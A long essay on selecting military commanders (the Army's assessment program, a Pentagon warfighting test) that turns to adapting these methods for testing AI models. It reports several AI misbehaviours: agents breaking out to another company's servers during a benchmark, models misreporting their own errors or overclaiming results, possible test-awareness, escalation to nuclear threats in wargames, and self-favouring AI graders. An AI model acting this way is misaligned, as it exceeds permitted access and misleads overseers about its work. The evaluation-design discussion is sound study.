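An average move of eight places is about what chance would produce, because randomly shuffling 23 names moves each one by nearly eight places on average. So the new assessment and the old file scores hardly agreed about these officers. That isn't very surprising, since alternates sit close together on the board's list and probably have similar files. The trial could not show which ranking was better, and McConville and McGee conceded that they did not know whether they had it right. The Army nevertheless required everyone competing for battalion command to go through the Battalion Commander Assessment Program (BCAP) from January 2020.

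### Four days at Fort Knox

In January and February 2020, 750 lieutenant colonels came to Fort Knox, Kentucky, after a board recommended them based on their files. Spain, an Army colonel who advised the program's designers and moderated one of the interview panels, describes what happened there.

During the first three days the candidates took a fitness test and tests of reasoning, personality and "strategic talent", wrote an argumentative essay, and talked to a psychologist. They also went through an outdoor obstacle course in teams, which was meant to show how they led and solved problems.

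Before the candidates arrived, the Army emailed a ten-minute survey to officers who had worked alongside or under them. The main question was whether the candidate should command a battalion. More than 65 percent replied, compared with less than 15 percent for a typical Army survey. The vast majority of candidates had the support of the vast majority of their colleagues. Such results are little help in ranking good officers, but they can identify the few whom many colleagues distrust.

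On the fourth day, a panel interviewed each candidate for 30 minutes. The voting members were three generals and two senior colonels, all former battalion and brigade commanders. A command sergeant major, a psychologist and a moderator also sat on the panel but did not vote.

A black curtain hid the candidate from the panel, and candidates were not allowed to name the jobs they had held. In a check of these measures, the sergeants major mistook half of the minority candidates for white. Panels could still usually tell a candidate's gender from the voice, and they sometimes heard an accent. Candidates also had to wait 30 seconds before each answer, so that people who think aloud had no advantage over those who think silently.

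The panel members trained for a full day. Each member independently scored three mock candidates, one strong, one moderate and one weak, and then the whole group discussed the scores. The panels repeated this with three new mock candidates. In the real interviews, if two members disagreed widely, the moderator asked both to explain their reasons, starting with the junior member. Members cast their final votes in secret.

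These measures should make the ratings more reliable, because they give the panels a common standard and keep a general from swaying a colonel, but they don't test whether the standard is right.

The interview was better suited to judging leadership than strategy. Panels asked about specific past events, such as a time when the candidate had advised a subordinate about a serious problem, and avoided hypothetical questions. This is a sensible way to find out how officers treat people. But few lieutenant colonels have chosen the aims of a campaign or had to out-think an enemy general, so they have little experience of strategy to describe. Spain also doesn't mention any event during the four days in which candidates faced an opponent who was trying to win.

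### How much each part counted

Spain reports that McConville asked the Army's 12 four-star generals to set the weights for 2020, but does not say what the weights were. The Army published weights in January 2025. By then it had extended the program to colonels and sergeants major and was calling it the Command Assessment Program. The table combines figures from Byerly's *The Command Assessment Program Decoded* (2025) with figures an Army spokeswoman gave Task & Purpose for its article *Army program that includes peer reviews ahead of command selection*.

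| Part of the final score | Lieutenant colonels | Colonels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File review | 40% | 50% |
| Spoken communication | 15% | 10% |
| Written communication | 10% | 10% |
| Leadership strengths | 10% | 10% |
| Physical fitness | 25% together with strategic potential | 10% |
| Strategic potential | 25% together with physical fitness | 10% |

Half of the leadership score came from an interview and half from the survey of peers and subordinates, so the survey counted for only 5 percent of the final score. But at least in 2020, the survey could matter much more, because panels saw the replies before they voted on whether a candidate was ready for command, and an officer who lost that vote was ruled out regardless of their other scores.

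The weights can also be misleading because a part's influence depends on how widely its scores vary. Suppose colonels' file scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, because boards have already removed the weaker officers, while strategic potential scores have one of 15. The typical difference between two colonels' files then changes the final score about as much as the typical difference in strategic potential (0.5 × 3 = 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points), even though the file has five times the weight. The Army could prevent this by rescaling every part's scores to the same standard deviation.

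Neither Spain nor Byerly describes the contents of the test of strategic potential, and its name is poor evidence of what it measured. According to Army documents that Fletcher quotes in Army Times, the psychometric tests covered "cognitive capacity, emotional intelligence, conscientiousness, self-awareness" and other traits. If the test of strategic potential mostly measured reasoning, it measured an ability that helps a strategist but falls well short of strategic competence. Byerly, who went through the program and supports it, describes the qualities it rewards as skills outside an officer's warfighting expertise that make that expertise more effective.

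### What the 2020 results show

The Army selected 436 of the 750 officers. If it had judged them on their files alone, it would not have selected 150 of those 436. The panels also found that 25 officers whom the old system would have chosen were not ready for command, in many cases because of strong and consistent evidence of toxic behavior.

If the old system would also have filled 436 places from this group, 150 officers lost a place because of the program. The panels rejected 25 of them. The other 125 or so passed the panels' vote on readiness but fell too far down the ranking, so the scores caused most of the changes.

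These numbers show that the program changed many decisions, but they don't show that it improved them. Choosing 436 of the 750 officers by lottery would have changed more decisions than the program did. About 42 percent of those chosen, or 183 officers, would have been people the file review would have turned down.

The 25 rejections are more convincing than the changes in ranking. If many colleagues independently report that an officer bullies people, they are probably right, and an army has good reason not to give that officer command of 500 soldiers, even if the officer is a good tactician. It is much less clear that an officer who writes a better essay and gives better answers behind a curtain will command better than one with a stronger personnel file.

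In exit surveys, 96 percent of candidates and 95 percent of panelists called the program a better way to select commanders. Two months later, when the candidates knew their results, 97 percent wanted it to continue, even though more than 40 percent of the 750 had not won a command. These responses suggest that the process felt fair, but they don't show that it predicts who will command well. Kahneman felt just as sure of his assessments of Israeli officer candidates, which had almost no validity.

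The program was also fairly cheap, at $2.5 million in 2020, or about $3,300 per candidate. These figures exclude the time of the candidates and of 72 generals, more than a fifth of the Army's one- and two-star officers.

The Army most needed to know whether officers with higher scores became better commanders. Spain wrote before the first class had taken command, too early to answer this, and the later articles by Byerly, Fletcher and Task & Purpose report no comparison between scores and performance in command. Wormuth, the Army secretary under President Biden, said in a podcast that officers who came through the program were "a lot less likely to have counterproductive leadership tendencies". This is plausible because the panels screened for those tendencies, but Fletcher's article gives no figures to support it.

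The Army could have done such a study. A class of 436 commanders gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation as low as 0.13, well below the correlations usually found for assessment centers. Battalion commands last about two years, so the first class had finished long before 2025. The Army could have compared these commanders' scores with what their soldiers said about them, how many of their junior officers stayed in the Army, and how they did at the training centers. Range restriction would still have weakened these comparisons.

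### The dispute over the program

In December 2024 the Army relieved General Charles Hamilton, the head of Army Materiel Command, after an investigation found that he had tried to use his authority to get a subordinate selected for battalion command. An Army spokeswoman told Task & Purpose that the program had "withstood attempted interference". The case shows that a four-star general's attempt to influence the result could be caught, but not how often lower-profile attempts went unnoticed or whether the old boards were any easier to influence.

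In 2024, a record 54 percent of officers eligible for battalion command declined to compete for it. The earlier rate was about 40 percent, but sources disagree about the period it covers. Fletcher dates it to 2019, before the Army introduced the program widely, while Task & Purpose calls it the average from 2019 until 2024. Either way, a large share of officers declined well before the 2024 jump, so the program can't explain all of the reluctance.

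Distrust of the selection process may explain why some officers decline the chance to command. Byerly remembers officers in 2020 who felt blindsided because the rules they had followed for more than 16 years changed at the last moment. In the Army's 2024 survey, officers who declined mostly gave personal and family reasons, such as being eligible to retire or wanting to keep their families in one place. Officers may be reluctant to tell the Army that they distrust its selection process, but the reasons they gave are believable, since a command usually means another move.

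Whatever the cause, a smaller pool of candidates weakens any selection method. Suppose 1,900 officers are eligible for 450 commands. If 40 percent decline, the Army chooses from 1,140, and the average score of those selected is about 0.97 standard deviations above that of the pool. If 54 percent decline, it chooses from 874, and the advantage shrinks to about 0.77. The Army then loses about a fifth of the benefit of testing, even if those who decline are no better than those who compete. It loses more if the best officers are the most likely to leave for civilian jobs.

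Wormuth made the program permanent in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Her directive required the Army to publish selection rates, weights and other data every year. The Army also began a review of retention and of demographic trends before and after the program began. Her successor, Dan Driscoll, downgraded the program and put it under review. Officials announced a new name, the Army Warrior Leader Certification, but the Army soon cancelled the program and went back to choosing commanders based on their files.

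The Army did not explain the decision in detail. A spokesman told Task & Purpose only that it was in line with a June 20 Pentagon memo ordering a review of officer evaluations, promotion boards and command selection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "good riddance" to the program, according to Fox News, which described the boards in its headline as "aimed at eliminating bias". Hegseth had long argued that diversity efforts had weakened the armed forces, and the program's designers had openly tried to assemble diverse panels and protect minority candidates.

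Panel members often could not tell through the curtain which candidates belonged to a minority, so it is harder to argue that the panels favored minorities. The curtain does less to rebut claims about women, because their voices usually revealed their sex. The Army generally doesn't publish the demographics of those it selects, so outsiders can't check whether any group did better or worse than under the old system.

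Critics also wanted the military to pay more attention to fighting. Stuart Scheller, a former Marine lieutenant colonel whom Hegseth chose to lead the review, argues that officers learn they only have to make their boss think they are the best at their job. That is a fair criticism of file review, but it is an odd reason to cancel a program that also asked peers and subordinates for their opinions, because returning to file review made officers' careers depend more on what their bosses thought.

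A former officer who took part in three of the program's selections defended it to Task & Purpose, saying that anonymous feedback often exposed bullies and that panels could easily distinguish one person with a grudge from several who described the same extreme behavior. *Congressman Crow Calls on Secretary Hegseth to Uphold Merit-Based Evaluations* (2025), a press release from Rep. Jason Crow's office, describes a letter asking Hegseth to explain why he was considering ending the program. Crow, a Democrat and former Army Ranger, signed the letter with Don Bacon, a Republican and retired Air Force general.

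The feedback may also have changed how officers behaved. Major Carlos De Castro Pretelt wrote in the Army's professional journal, as quoted by Task & Purpose, that the program might finally have given officers a reason to understand how their subordinates saw them. If so, it could have done some good even if its scores predicted nothing. But officers who know their subordinates will grade them may avoid necessary but unpopular decisions. The program's leaders tried to limit this by reminding panels that commanders sometimes have to be stern.

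The program's defenders could not show that it chose better commanders, and the Army cancelled it without publishing evidence that it chose worse ones.

### The Joint Warfighter Evaluation

On May 20, 2026, Hegseth ordered a new measure of "joint warfighting ability" for officers and noncommissioned officers, according to Task & Purpose's *Hegseth directs 'joint warfighting ability' be considered for officer, NCO promotions* (2026). Joint warfare means that several services fight together, and Scheller thought the old system missed this skill. A Pentagon spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the Pentagon wanted "objective, data-driven" promotion standards, but did not explain how the measure would work.

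On May 28 Anthony Tata, the under secretary for personnel, set up a team to design a test for colonels and Navy captains being considered for their first star. Tata wrote that it would assess their "operational analysis, communications, and decision-making skills", and put Scheller in charge of the committee leading the work. US law already requires these officers to have served at least 22 months in a joint assignment. Katherine Kuzminski, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Task & Purpose that officers can treat the assignment as box checking. A test could at least show whether they had learned anything from it.

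Fifteen Democratic members of Congress questioned the plan in a letter of July 27 (Office of Rep. Cisneros, 2026). They objected that Scheller, a former lieutenant colonel, would lead the design of a test for future generals. They also asked what legal authority the Pentagon had, whether it would brief Congress before deciding, and whether serving generals could reject the criteria. Scheller's rank is weak evidence of the test's quality, since psychologists who design good selection tests have usually never held the job they test for. But it would help to involve people who have commanded at that level, because they know which decisions a new general has to make.

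The lawmakers' other complaint was that Hegseth had removed or blocked 22 prospective one-star officers within a year without explanation. Two unnamed US officials described similar interventions to NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), and one said Hegseth was weeding out officers for ideological reasons. The Pentagon denied it. Even a perfect test can't ensure that the best commanders get promoted if a defense secretary strikes names from the promotion list for reasons other than ability. Publishing scores would make such interventions easier to notice, though, because people could see when a high-scoring officer had disappeared from the list.

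Hegseth announced the finished plan on September 22, calling the test an "objective equalizer" because the scenario "only cares about operational decisions under pressure". The test has six versions, one for each service and one for the Joint Staff, ranging from online simulations to in-person wargames, according to Human Events' *Pentagon to require testing for generals before promotion* (2026). Each is meant to show whether an officer can analyze a fight, communicate a plan, adapt to an enemy and make the decisions needed to win. Boards will consider the result alongside the existing criteria, starting with promotions in fiscal year 2027.

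*Pentagon Adds Battlefield Test to General Officer Promotions* (Davis, 2026) summarizes a report in The Hill that lists the formats as written exams, digital wargames, interactive simulations and AI-enabled evaluations. None of these accounts specifies which service uses which format, how the Pentagon scores the answers, or what the AI does. An AI system might play the enemy, decide the results of clashes or grade the officers' reasoning, and each use could fail differently. A weak AI opponent would lose to plans that a competent enemy would defeat, while a poor AI grader might score a well-written plan above a better one.

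In an August 12 memo, Tata asked for weekly updates on a pilot, according to *Pentagon To Launch Battlefield-Style Evaluation For General Promotions Under Hegseth* (Scott, 2026). Coverage of the test through early December 2026 included no results from the pilot.

*Hegseth Puts Warfighting Skills at the Center of Military Promotions* (Eastman, 2026), which supports the evaluation, likens it to the Louisiana Maneuvers of 1941, with AI added. The maneuvers put generals in charge of real troops for weeks. An online simulation can't do that, but it can give every candidate the same problem with the same forces. Donald Vandergriff, who has long advocated choosing officers through wargames, argues in *Revamping the Military Promotion and Personnel System* that the games should be free play. The new test could meet that standard if it is a digital wargame against another officer, but not if it is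 a written exam, which has no opponent.

The evaluation is meant to test something closer to strategic competence than the Army's program did, because officers have to adapt to an enemy. It probably tests the operational level of war more than the strategic level, since the scenario is likely to set the aims, as scenarios do at Fort Irwin.

### Evidence that would show whether it works

In 2024, the Government Accountability Office recommended that all four services it reviewed plan how to evaluate their officer evaluation systems. The Pentagon could plan how to evaluate the new test before its scores affect many careers. It would need several kinds of evidence to show that the test works.

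- The same officers should get similar scores in two different scenarios. If one wargame has a reliability of 0.3, and the ability behind it has a true correlation of 0.5 with later performance, the score from that wargame will have a correlation of only about 0.27 (0.5 × √0.3).
- Graders who work separately, whether people or AI systems, should agree on the scores. They should also give a sound decision the same score whether or not the simulated battle went well.
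- Scores should not depend much on coaching, which raised them quickly in Think Like a Commander, or on hearing about the scenario from a colleague. Giving everyone the same practice and changing the scenarios often would help.
- The scores should predict something that bosses who have seen them can't influence. AT&T kept its scores secret, but the Pentagon plans to show them to promotion boards almost at once, so later promotions will be poor evidence. Results against an independent opposing force would be better, as would decisions in major exercises that experts grade without knowing the score.
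- The scores should improve on predictions from the file alone. If they merely identify the officers whom boards would have picked anyway, the test adds little.
- Researchers should follow the colonels who are passed over as well as those who are promoted. Many will stay in demanding jobs, where researchers can compare high and low scorers doing similar work. This would reduce the problem of range restriction.

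Having six versions of the test slows all of this down, because evidence that the Navy's version works would be little evidence that the Army's does if one is a wargame and the other a written exam. A study needs about 194 officers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. A service that promotes 30 colonels a year and studies only them would need more than six years to collect that many. Following everyone who takes the test would be much faster.

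## Which of these practices can be adapted for AI systems

The Pentagon plans to use AI to help test its officers, and companies and governments already test AI systems themselves. They put language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text, through simulated crises, strategy games, office work and attacks on computer networks. Testing whether a model can out-think an opponent raises many of the problems armies have faced when assessing officers. Some of these are much easier to solve with a model, but others are harder.

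### What changes when the candidate is a model

Telling a commander who wins 60 percent of evenly matched battles from one who wins 50 percent takes about 150 battles, and hardly any general fights that many. A tester can put an AI model through 150 simulated battles within days by running many copies at once. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break into a simulated company network in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. At that price, 150 attempts would cost about $25,000, or one ten-thousandth of the cost of Millennium Challenge.

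A tester can also save a position and return to it, so that each model takes over the same army on the same day. If the forces are unequal, the models can swap sides to even out the advantage. For example, Blue might win 70 percent of games between equal players. If model A beats model B in 80 percent of games as Blue and 40 percent as Red, A averages 60 percent. Both models played Blue equally often, so Blue's advantage can't explain A's lead.

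But models change much faster than people do. The institute spent five months building its network, called Zero Energy, and expected it to stay difficult for some time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every attempt. By November, two newer OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. The Army needed about two years to see how its first class of tested battalion commanders performed. A model's maker would probably replace it before a similar study ended, and a good record for one version is weaker evidence about the next.

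An assessment of an AI system also tests the instructions, software tools and safeguards around the model, because they all affect what the system does. The institute switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking, so it didn't test the version that the public uses.

Models may have read about the test before taking it. Epoch AI, a research group, had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. The game is nearly ten years old, so people have written a great deal about it. To check whether this helped the models, the researchers also used a sequel that came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that at the hardest settings, GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its runs in the original and 35 percent in the sequel. Top human players win an estimated 85 percent in the original and 95 percent in the sequel. Prior knowledge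 evidently can't explain all of the model's success, but the comparison doesn't show how much that knowledge helped, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier.

Newly invented games further reduce the risk that a model has seen the test material before. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) uses 121 two-player grid games, most of them previously unpublished, and compares models' judgments of the games with those of more than 450 people. These games are variants of tic-tac-toe, so they are very different from a military campaign. A scenario closer to war is harder to make new, because a model has probably read several accounts of a battle like Cannae and may recognize it even if the names are changed.

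A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises this possibility for judgments about war.

Finally, abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the abilities of even the newest models "jagged". Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics tests but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. People are often better at one of these than the other too. But *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested two small, cheap language models on a new strategy game and found that, even when the program let them choose only legal moves, they played worse than a player that chose among those moves at random. Few people who could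 write as fluently as these models would play that badly. The leading models are far stronger, but the result is a reason not to judge a model's play by how well it writes.

### Why repetition cannot replace variety

Running one good scenario hundreds of times because trials are cheap is risky, as the results of *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) show. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, some with a deadline and some without. Each model played 12 games against the other two and one against a copy of itself. The table leaves out the games against copies.

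| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

A tester who used only crises without a deadline would have ranked Claude first and GPT-5.2 last, but the two switched places in crises with deadlines.

The number of games is small. If deadlines made no difference, chance would still produce a split as uneven as Claude's about 6 percent of the time, and the same is true of GPT-5.2's. The two reversals also share the six games that Claude and GPT-5.2 played against each other, in which Claude won all three without a deadline and lost all three with one. Payne adds that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else about those scenarios may have mattered. Whatever the cause, a tester who chose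 different scenarios would have found a different winner.

A design example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model wins 60 percent of its games on average over all the scenarios a tester cares about, but its win rate varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The tester can afford 150 runs and has to decide how many scenarios to spread them over. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured win rate and the true 60 percent, is

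standard error = √(0.20² / S + 0.20 / N)

where S is the number of scenarios and N the total number of runs. The first term is the luck of which scenarios the tester picked. The second is the luck within the games. (A single game has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and 0.04 of that comes from differences between scenarios, which leaves 0.20.)

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error, in percentage points |
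| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 150 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 |
| 150 | 1 | 4 |

More runs hardly help if the scenarios stay the same. The standard error is still 20 points with 15,000 runs of one scenario, and 6 points with 15,000 runs of ten scenarios. The tester would know precisely how well the model does in those ten scenarios, but much less about how well it would do in a new one.

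A tester who runs one scenario 150 times and treats the runs as independent evidence of general strategic ability will calculate a standard error of about 4 points instead of the correct 20.

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations that matter. If 150 scenarios are small variations on one map, the tester has something closer to one scenario. Existing tests often don't meet this assumption. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviews 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing language models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the review found that 27 percent relied at least partly on convenience sampling, or using whatever material was easy to get, and only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

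### A standing expert opposing team

Fort Irwin's opposing force is useful because it practices constantly and wants to win. Both would be just as useful for testing AI systems. A team whose permanent job was to beat AI systems would learn how they tend to behave and look for plans the test's designers had not thought of.

Zero Energy had some of the features a good test needs. The AI Security Institute built it with a security firm, SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had stronger defenses than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. But its defenses were all automated, and no security team watched for the intruder or responded. The test resembled a brigade's attack on a position with mines and wire but no defenders. The institute's trends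 report had already listed active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alarms as features that its earlier simulated networks lacked.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. At the usual 5 percent significance level, this rules out a true success rate below about 78 percent on this network from this starting position. Because the runs all used one scenario, they are much weaker evidence about other networks, and they can't show how the model would do against defenders who change their plans when they notice an attack.

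A test also can't rank candidates if they all pass it. GPT-6 Astra solved the network in all 11 runs that it finished, so only time and cost separate the two models. The older one was slower and more expensive, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Ranking is also hard when nearly everyone fails, as at Fort Irwin, where visiting brigades failed in 36 of 40 attacks. The AI Security Institute's earlier network, The Last Ones, was more informative when it was new because it divided the attack into 32 steps. Counting completed steps distinguishes between failed attempts, as measuring the margin of defeat does. The institute reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

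Crisis simulations have mostly used human experts as a standard of comparison. In 2024 Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US–China crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes their finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depended heavily on changes to the scenario. Payne adds that the models failed to distinguish meaningfully between different kinds of opponents. Like Think Like a Commander, which scores officers' answers against those of experts, this design shows where responses differ from the experts' but not who would have won. Payne's own games have a winner, but both players are models, and if all three models overlook the same weakness, none of them would exploit it in the others.

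The main obstacle to copying Fort Irwin is that human opponents can't play as often as models can. The regiment there fights a new opponent every month, whereas a model could play 150 games in a week. One possible design, proposed here, would have human experts play each model once in each of 30 scenarios and software opponents play the rest of the games. If the models that beat the software also tended to beat the experts, testers could put more trust in the games against software. If not, testers would rely on the 30 games against experts.

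Testers should also use several different opponents, because a model's results can depend on its opponent. In Payne's games, Claude beat Gemini 5–1 but drew 3–3 with GPT-5.2. Testers should keep a few opponents unchanged for years. Otherwise, when a new model does worse than an old one, they can't tell whether the model is weaker or the opponents have improved. Some of these unchanged opponents can be very simple. In *Legal Is Not Good*, a program that followed a short list of priorities, such as expanding and keeping a garrison, clearly beat one that searched one move ahead.

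### Free play with a neutral umpire

Most crisis simulations have models choose from a list of actions. Payne's had 30, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation with 27. A list makes results easy to compare and rule on, but it limits the candidate to moves that the designers thought of. It would probably not have included the couriers and signal lights that Van Riper used at Millennium Challenge. Zero Energy gave the attacker much more freedom. Both successful models tested their own hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

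Freedom in an exercise needs enforced limits, though. Patton drove his tanks through Texas in 1941 although the state was off limits, and AI agents can do something similar. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. An exercise for a capable model therefore has to run on computers that the model can't leave. If the model wins by exploiting a bug in the simulation, the umpires should record this separately from its other wins, because the bug isn't a weakness of the enemy.

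Open-ended moves also need an umpire, and the umpire for a thousand games will usually be another AI. Epstein tested how consistent such an umpire is, using 378 player actions from nine games. Players stated the odds that each action would work, the umpire turned those odds into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept every roll the same, so an outcome could change only if the umpire set a different target.

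When an AI umpire ruled on the same actions again, it changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes if it could only adjust a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent if it could set the number freely. A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the outcomes that the rulebook alone would have produced, but the total number of successes changed by only 8. This means 24 outcomes must have changed in one direction and 16 in the other, so the total alone would hide most of the disagreement. One of the exercise's four published findings depended on 15 rulings, and how often that finding appeared changed every time an AI umpire repeated its rulings.

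This is good evidence that an umpire should start from written rules, as the US Army's umpires did with minefields in 1941. It doesn't show which rulings were right, and if the rules overstate the effect of artillery, rulings that follow them will too. The players also followed a script, so they could not exploit an umpire's habits as a clever model might. Epstein, who is affiliated with the organization that built the exercise, lists eleven wargaming practices that AI testers could borrow. Most have not yet been tested in this setting.

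Fixed rules can also reward strategies that a government might not want from an adviser. The rules of Payne's simulation counted territory and knockouts, and Claude won its open-ended games by steadily escalating, often as far as threatening a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. Anyone adapting the exercise would have to specify beforehand which losses and risks are acceptable in winning.

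Restarts are a bigger risk with models than with troops, because they take almost no time or money and leave no trace unless somebody records them. Suppose a model wins half its games. A tester plays ten sets of 20 games, changes the model's instructions slightly before each set, and publishes the best one. Even if the changes did nothing, the model will win about 67 percent of the games in the best set, on average. The remedy is to log every run from the moment it starts, including the ones that crash.

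The institute's report on Zero Energy is a good model for this. It discloses that GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, which an unrelated technical fault cut short, so readers can choose to count it as a failure. It also reports a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than the designers intended. That error resembles the misplaced fleet in Millennium Challenge, but here the institute plans to separate the two questions in the next version by testing one starting point outside the network and another inside it.

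### Different exercises and blinded raters

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work come closest to an assessment center. Six models tried 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data center research and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and roughly the background information a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements in October. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

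Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in November. The six included the two that top Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a top rank on the index doesn't show that a model can do this work. An army that compared its file scores with performance in varied exercises might likewise find that a top file score doesn't show that someone can do well in the exercises.

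Epoch's tasks, such as making a chart or a research plan, may be hard to do well, but they lack an opponent, which limits them as a test of strategic competence. A single attempt at each task also doesn't separate luck from skill. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That makes sense for tracking what remains hard, but it means that average scores from different rounds may not be comparable.

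An assessment center adapted for strategy would use exercises that differ much more, such as a naval campaign, a price war and a negotiation, each with an opponent. Testers should report each exercise separately, because the exercise effect appears even among human candidates and there is no reason to expect a model's skill at negotiation to carry over to logistics.

Raters should know neither who made a decision nor how it turned out. If the software keeps a complete log, testers can easily hide the outcome by showing raters only the part before the decision. This would protect against the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found. Hiding the candidate's identity is harder, since experienced raters may recognize a model by its style. One proposal is to have a separate program rewrite all the plans in one format, though testers would have to check that it doesn't make any plan better or worse.

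AI raters are cheap enough to grade thousands of decisions, but Epstein cites research showing that they favor their own writing, and that the bias is stronger in models that are better at recognizing their own writing. A model should therefore not grade itself or a closely related model, and human experts should regrade a sample without seeing the AI's scores.

Even consistent raters may be measuring the wrong thing. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports from Bean and colleagues' review that more than half of the 445 benchmarks had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition. Slightly less than half had no reported argument or evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. Like the GAO's audit of officer evaluations, this review can show that testers failed to check their test, but not whether higher scorers do better later.

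Some checks don't require waiting for later results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks for convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that scores agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means that they don't agree too closely with tests of different abilities. For strategy, a model's results in a wargame should agree with its results in a price war against a live competitor. If the wargame results agree more closely with its scores for clear writing, the raters are probably rewarding clear writing. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that scores for AI agents should also correlate with an outside criterion, but a criterion for strategic competence is as hard to find for models as it is for generals.

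### After-action reviews checked against logs

An after-action review depends on the commander's honesty. Reviewers have a far better record when the commander is a model, because software can store every message the model received, every order it gave and every intermediate note it wrote.

The record is needed because a model's own account can be badly wrong. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the length limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It reported this flaw in its own setup as an important finding about the models' abilities. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one from a recent research paper. The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that method's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in the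 subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

Logs also help reviewers avoid blaming a candidate unfairly. Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, to imitate accidents in war. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step and the replacement led to full nuclear war. Both choices were already extreme, but a reviewer who saw only the result would have judged the model much more harshly than its decisions deserved.

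A log records what a model did and the reasons it wrote, but those reasons may not be what produced the decision. A model, like a human commander, can name a danger and then ignore it. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still predicted something less than a strike, and GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini on that turn.

Reviewers can also test a model's explanation by running the same position again, which wouldn't work with a colonel, who would remember the first battle. Suppose a model attacks on the left in 40 of 50 runs and explains that scouts reported a weak flank there. The reviewers delete the scouts' report and run the position another 50 times. If the model still attacks on the left about 40 times, the report was probably not the reason. If it does so only 10 times, the explanation is much more plausible. This is another proposal, and it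 would need care, because deleting one report can leave other clues to the same weakness.

### A register of decisions and forecasts

The forecasting tournaments described earlier worked because people gave their probabilities before anyone knew the answers. Payne's simulation builds this into every turn. Each model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's next action with a confidence level, and then chooses its own action. Both sides choose at the same time, so neither can adjust its forecast to what the other has done.

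Payne measured the forecasts on an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000. Claude's were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 forecast fairly accurately but lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, and Payne finds that it recognized such weaknesses without changing how it played. A register of forecasts can therefore help explain why a candidate lost, but accurate forecasts are not enough to show strategic competence.

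Simulation also removes a limit of the tournaments, which could score only one forecast from each pair of conditional questions, the one whose condition came true. In a simulation, the tester can save the position, run both branches of a choice many times and score both forecasts. Suppose a model gives a blockade a 70 percent chance of winning and an invasion 40 percent, so it chooses the blockade. If 100 runs of each produce 45 wins for the blockade and 60 for the invasion, the model chose the worse plan because it misjudged the odds. The results come close to what a selector most wants to know, but the measured odds are those of the simulation and depend on how well the simulated enemy plays.

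For forecasts about the real world, the register must record the date and the exact version of the model. A model that finished training in October may have been trained on reports of a September event, in which case its "forecast" of that event would only be recall. The entry should also include the options the model rejected, so that later reviewers can compare them with its choice.

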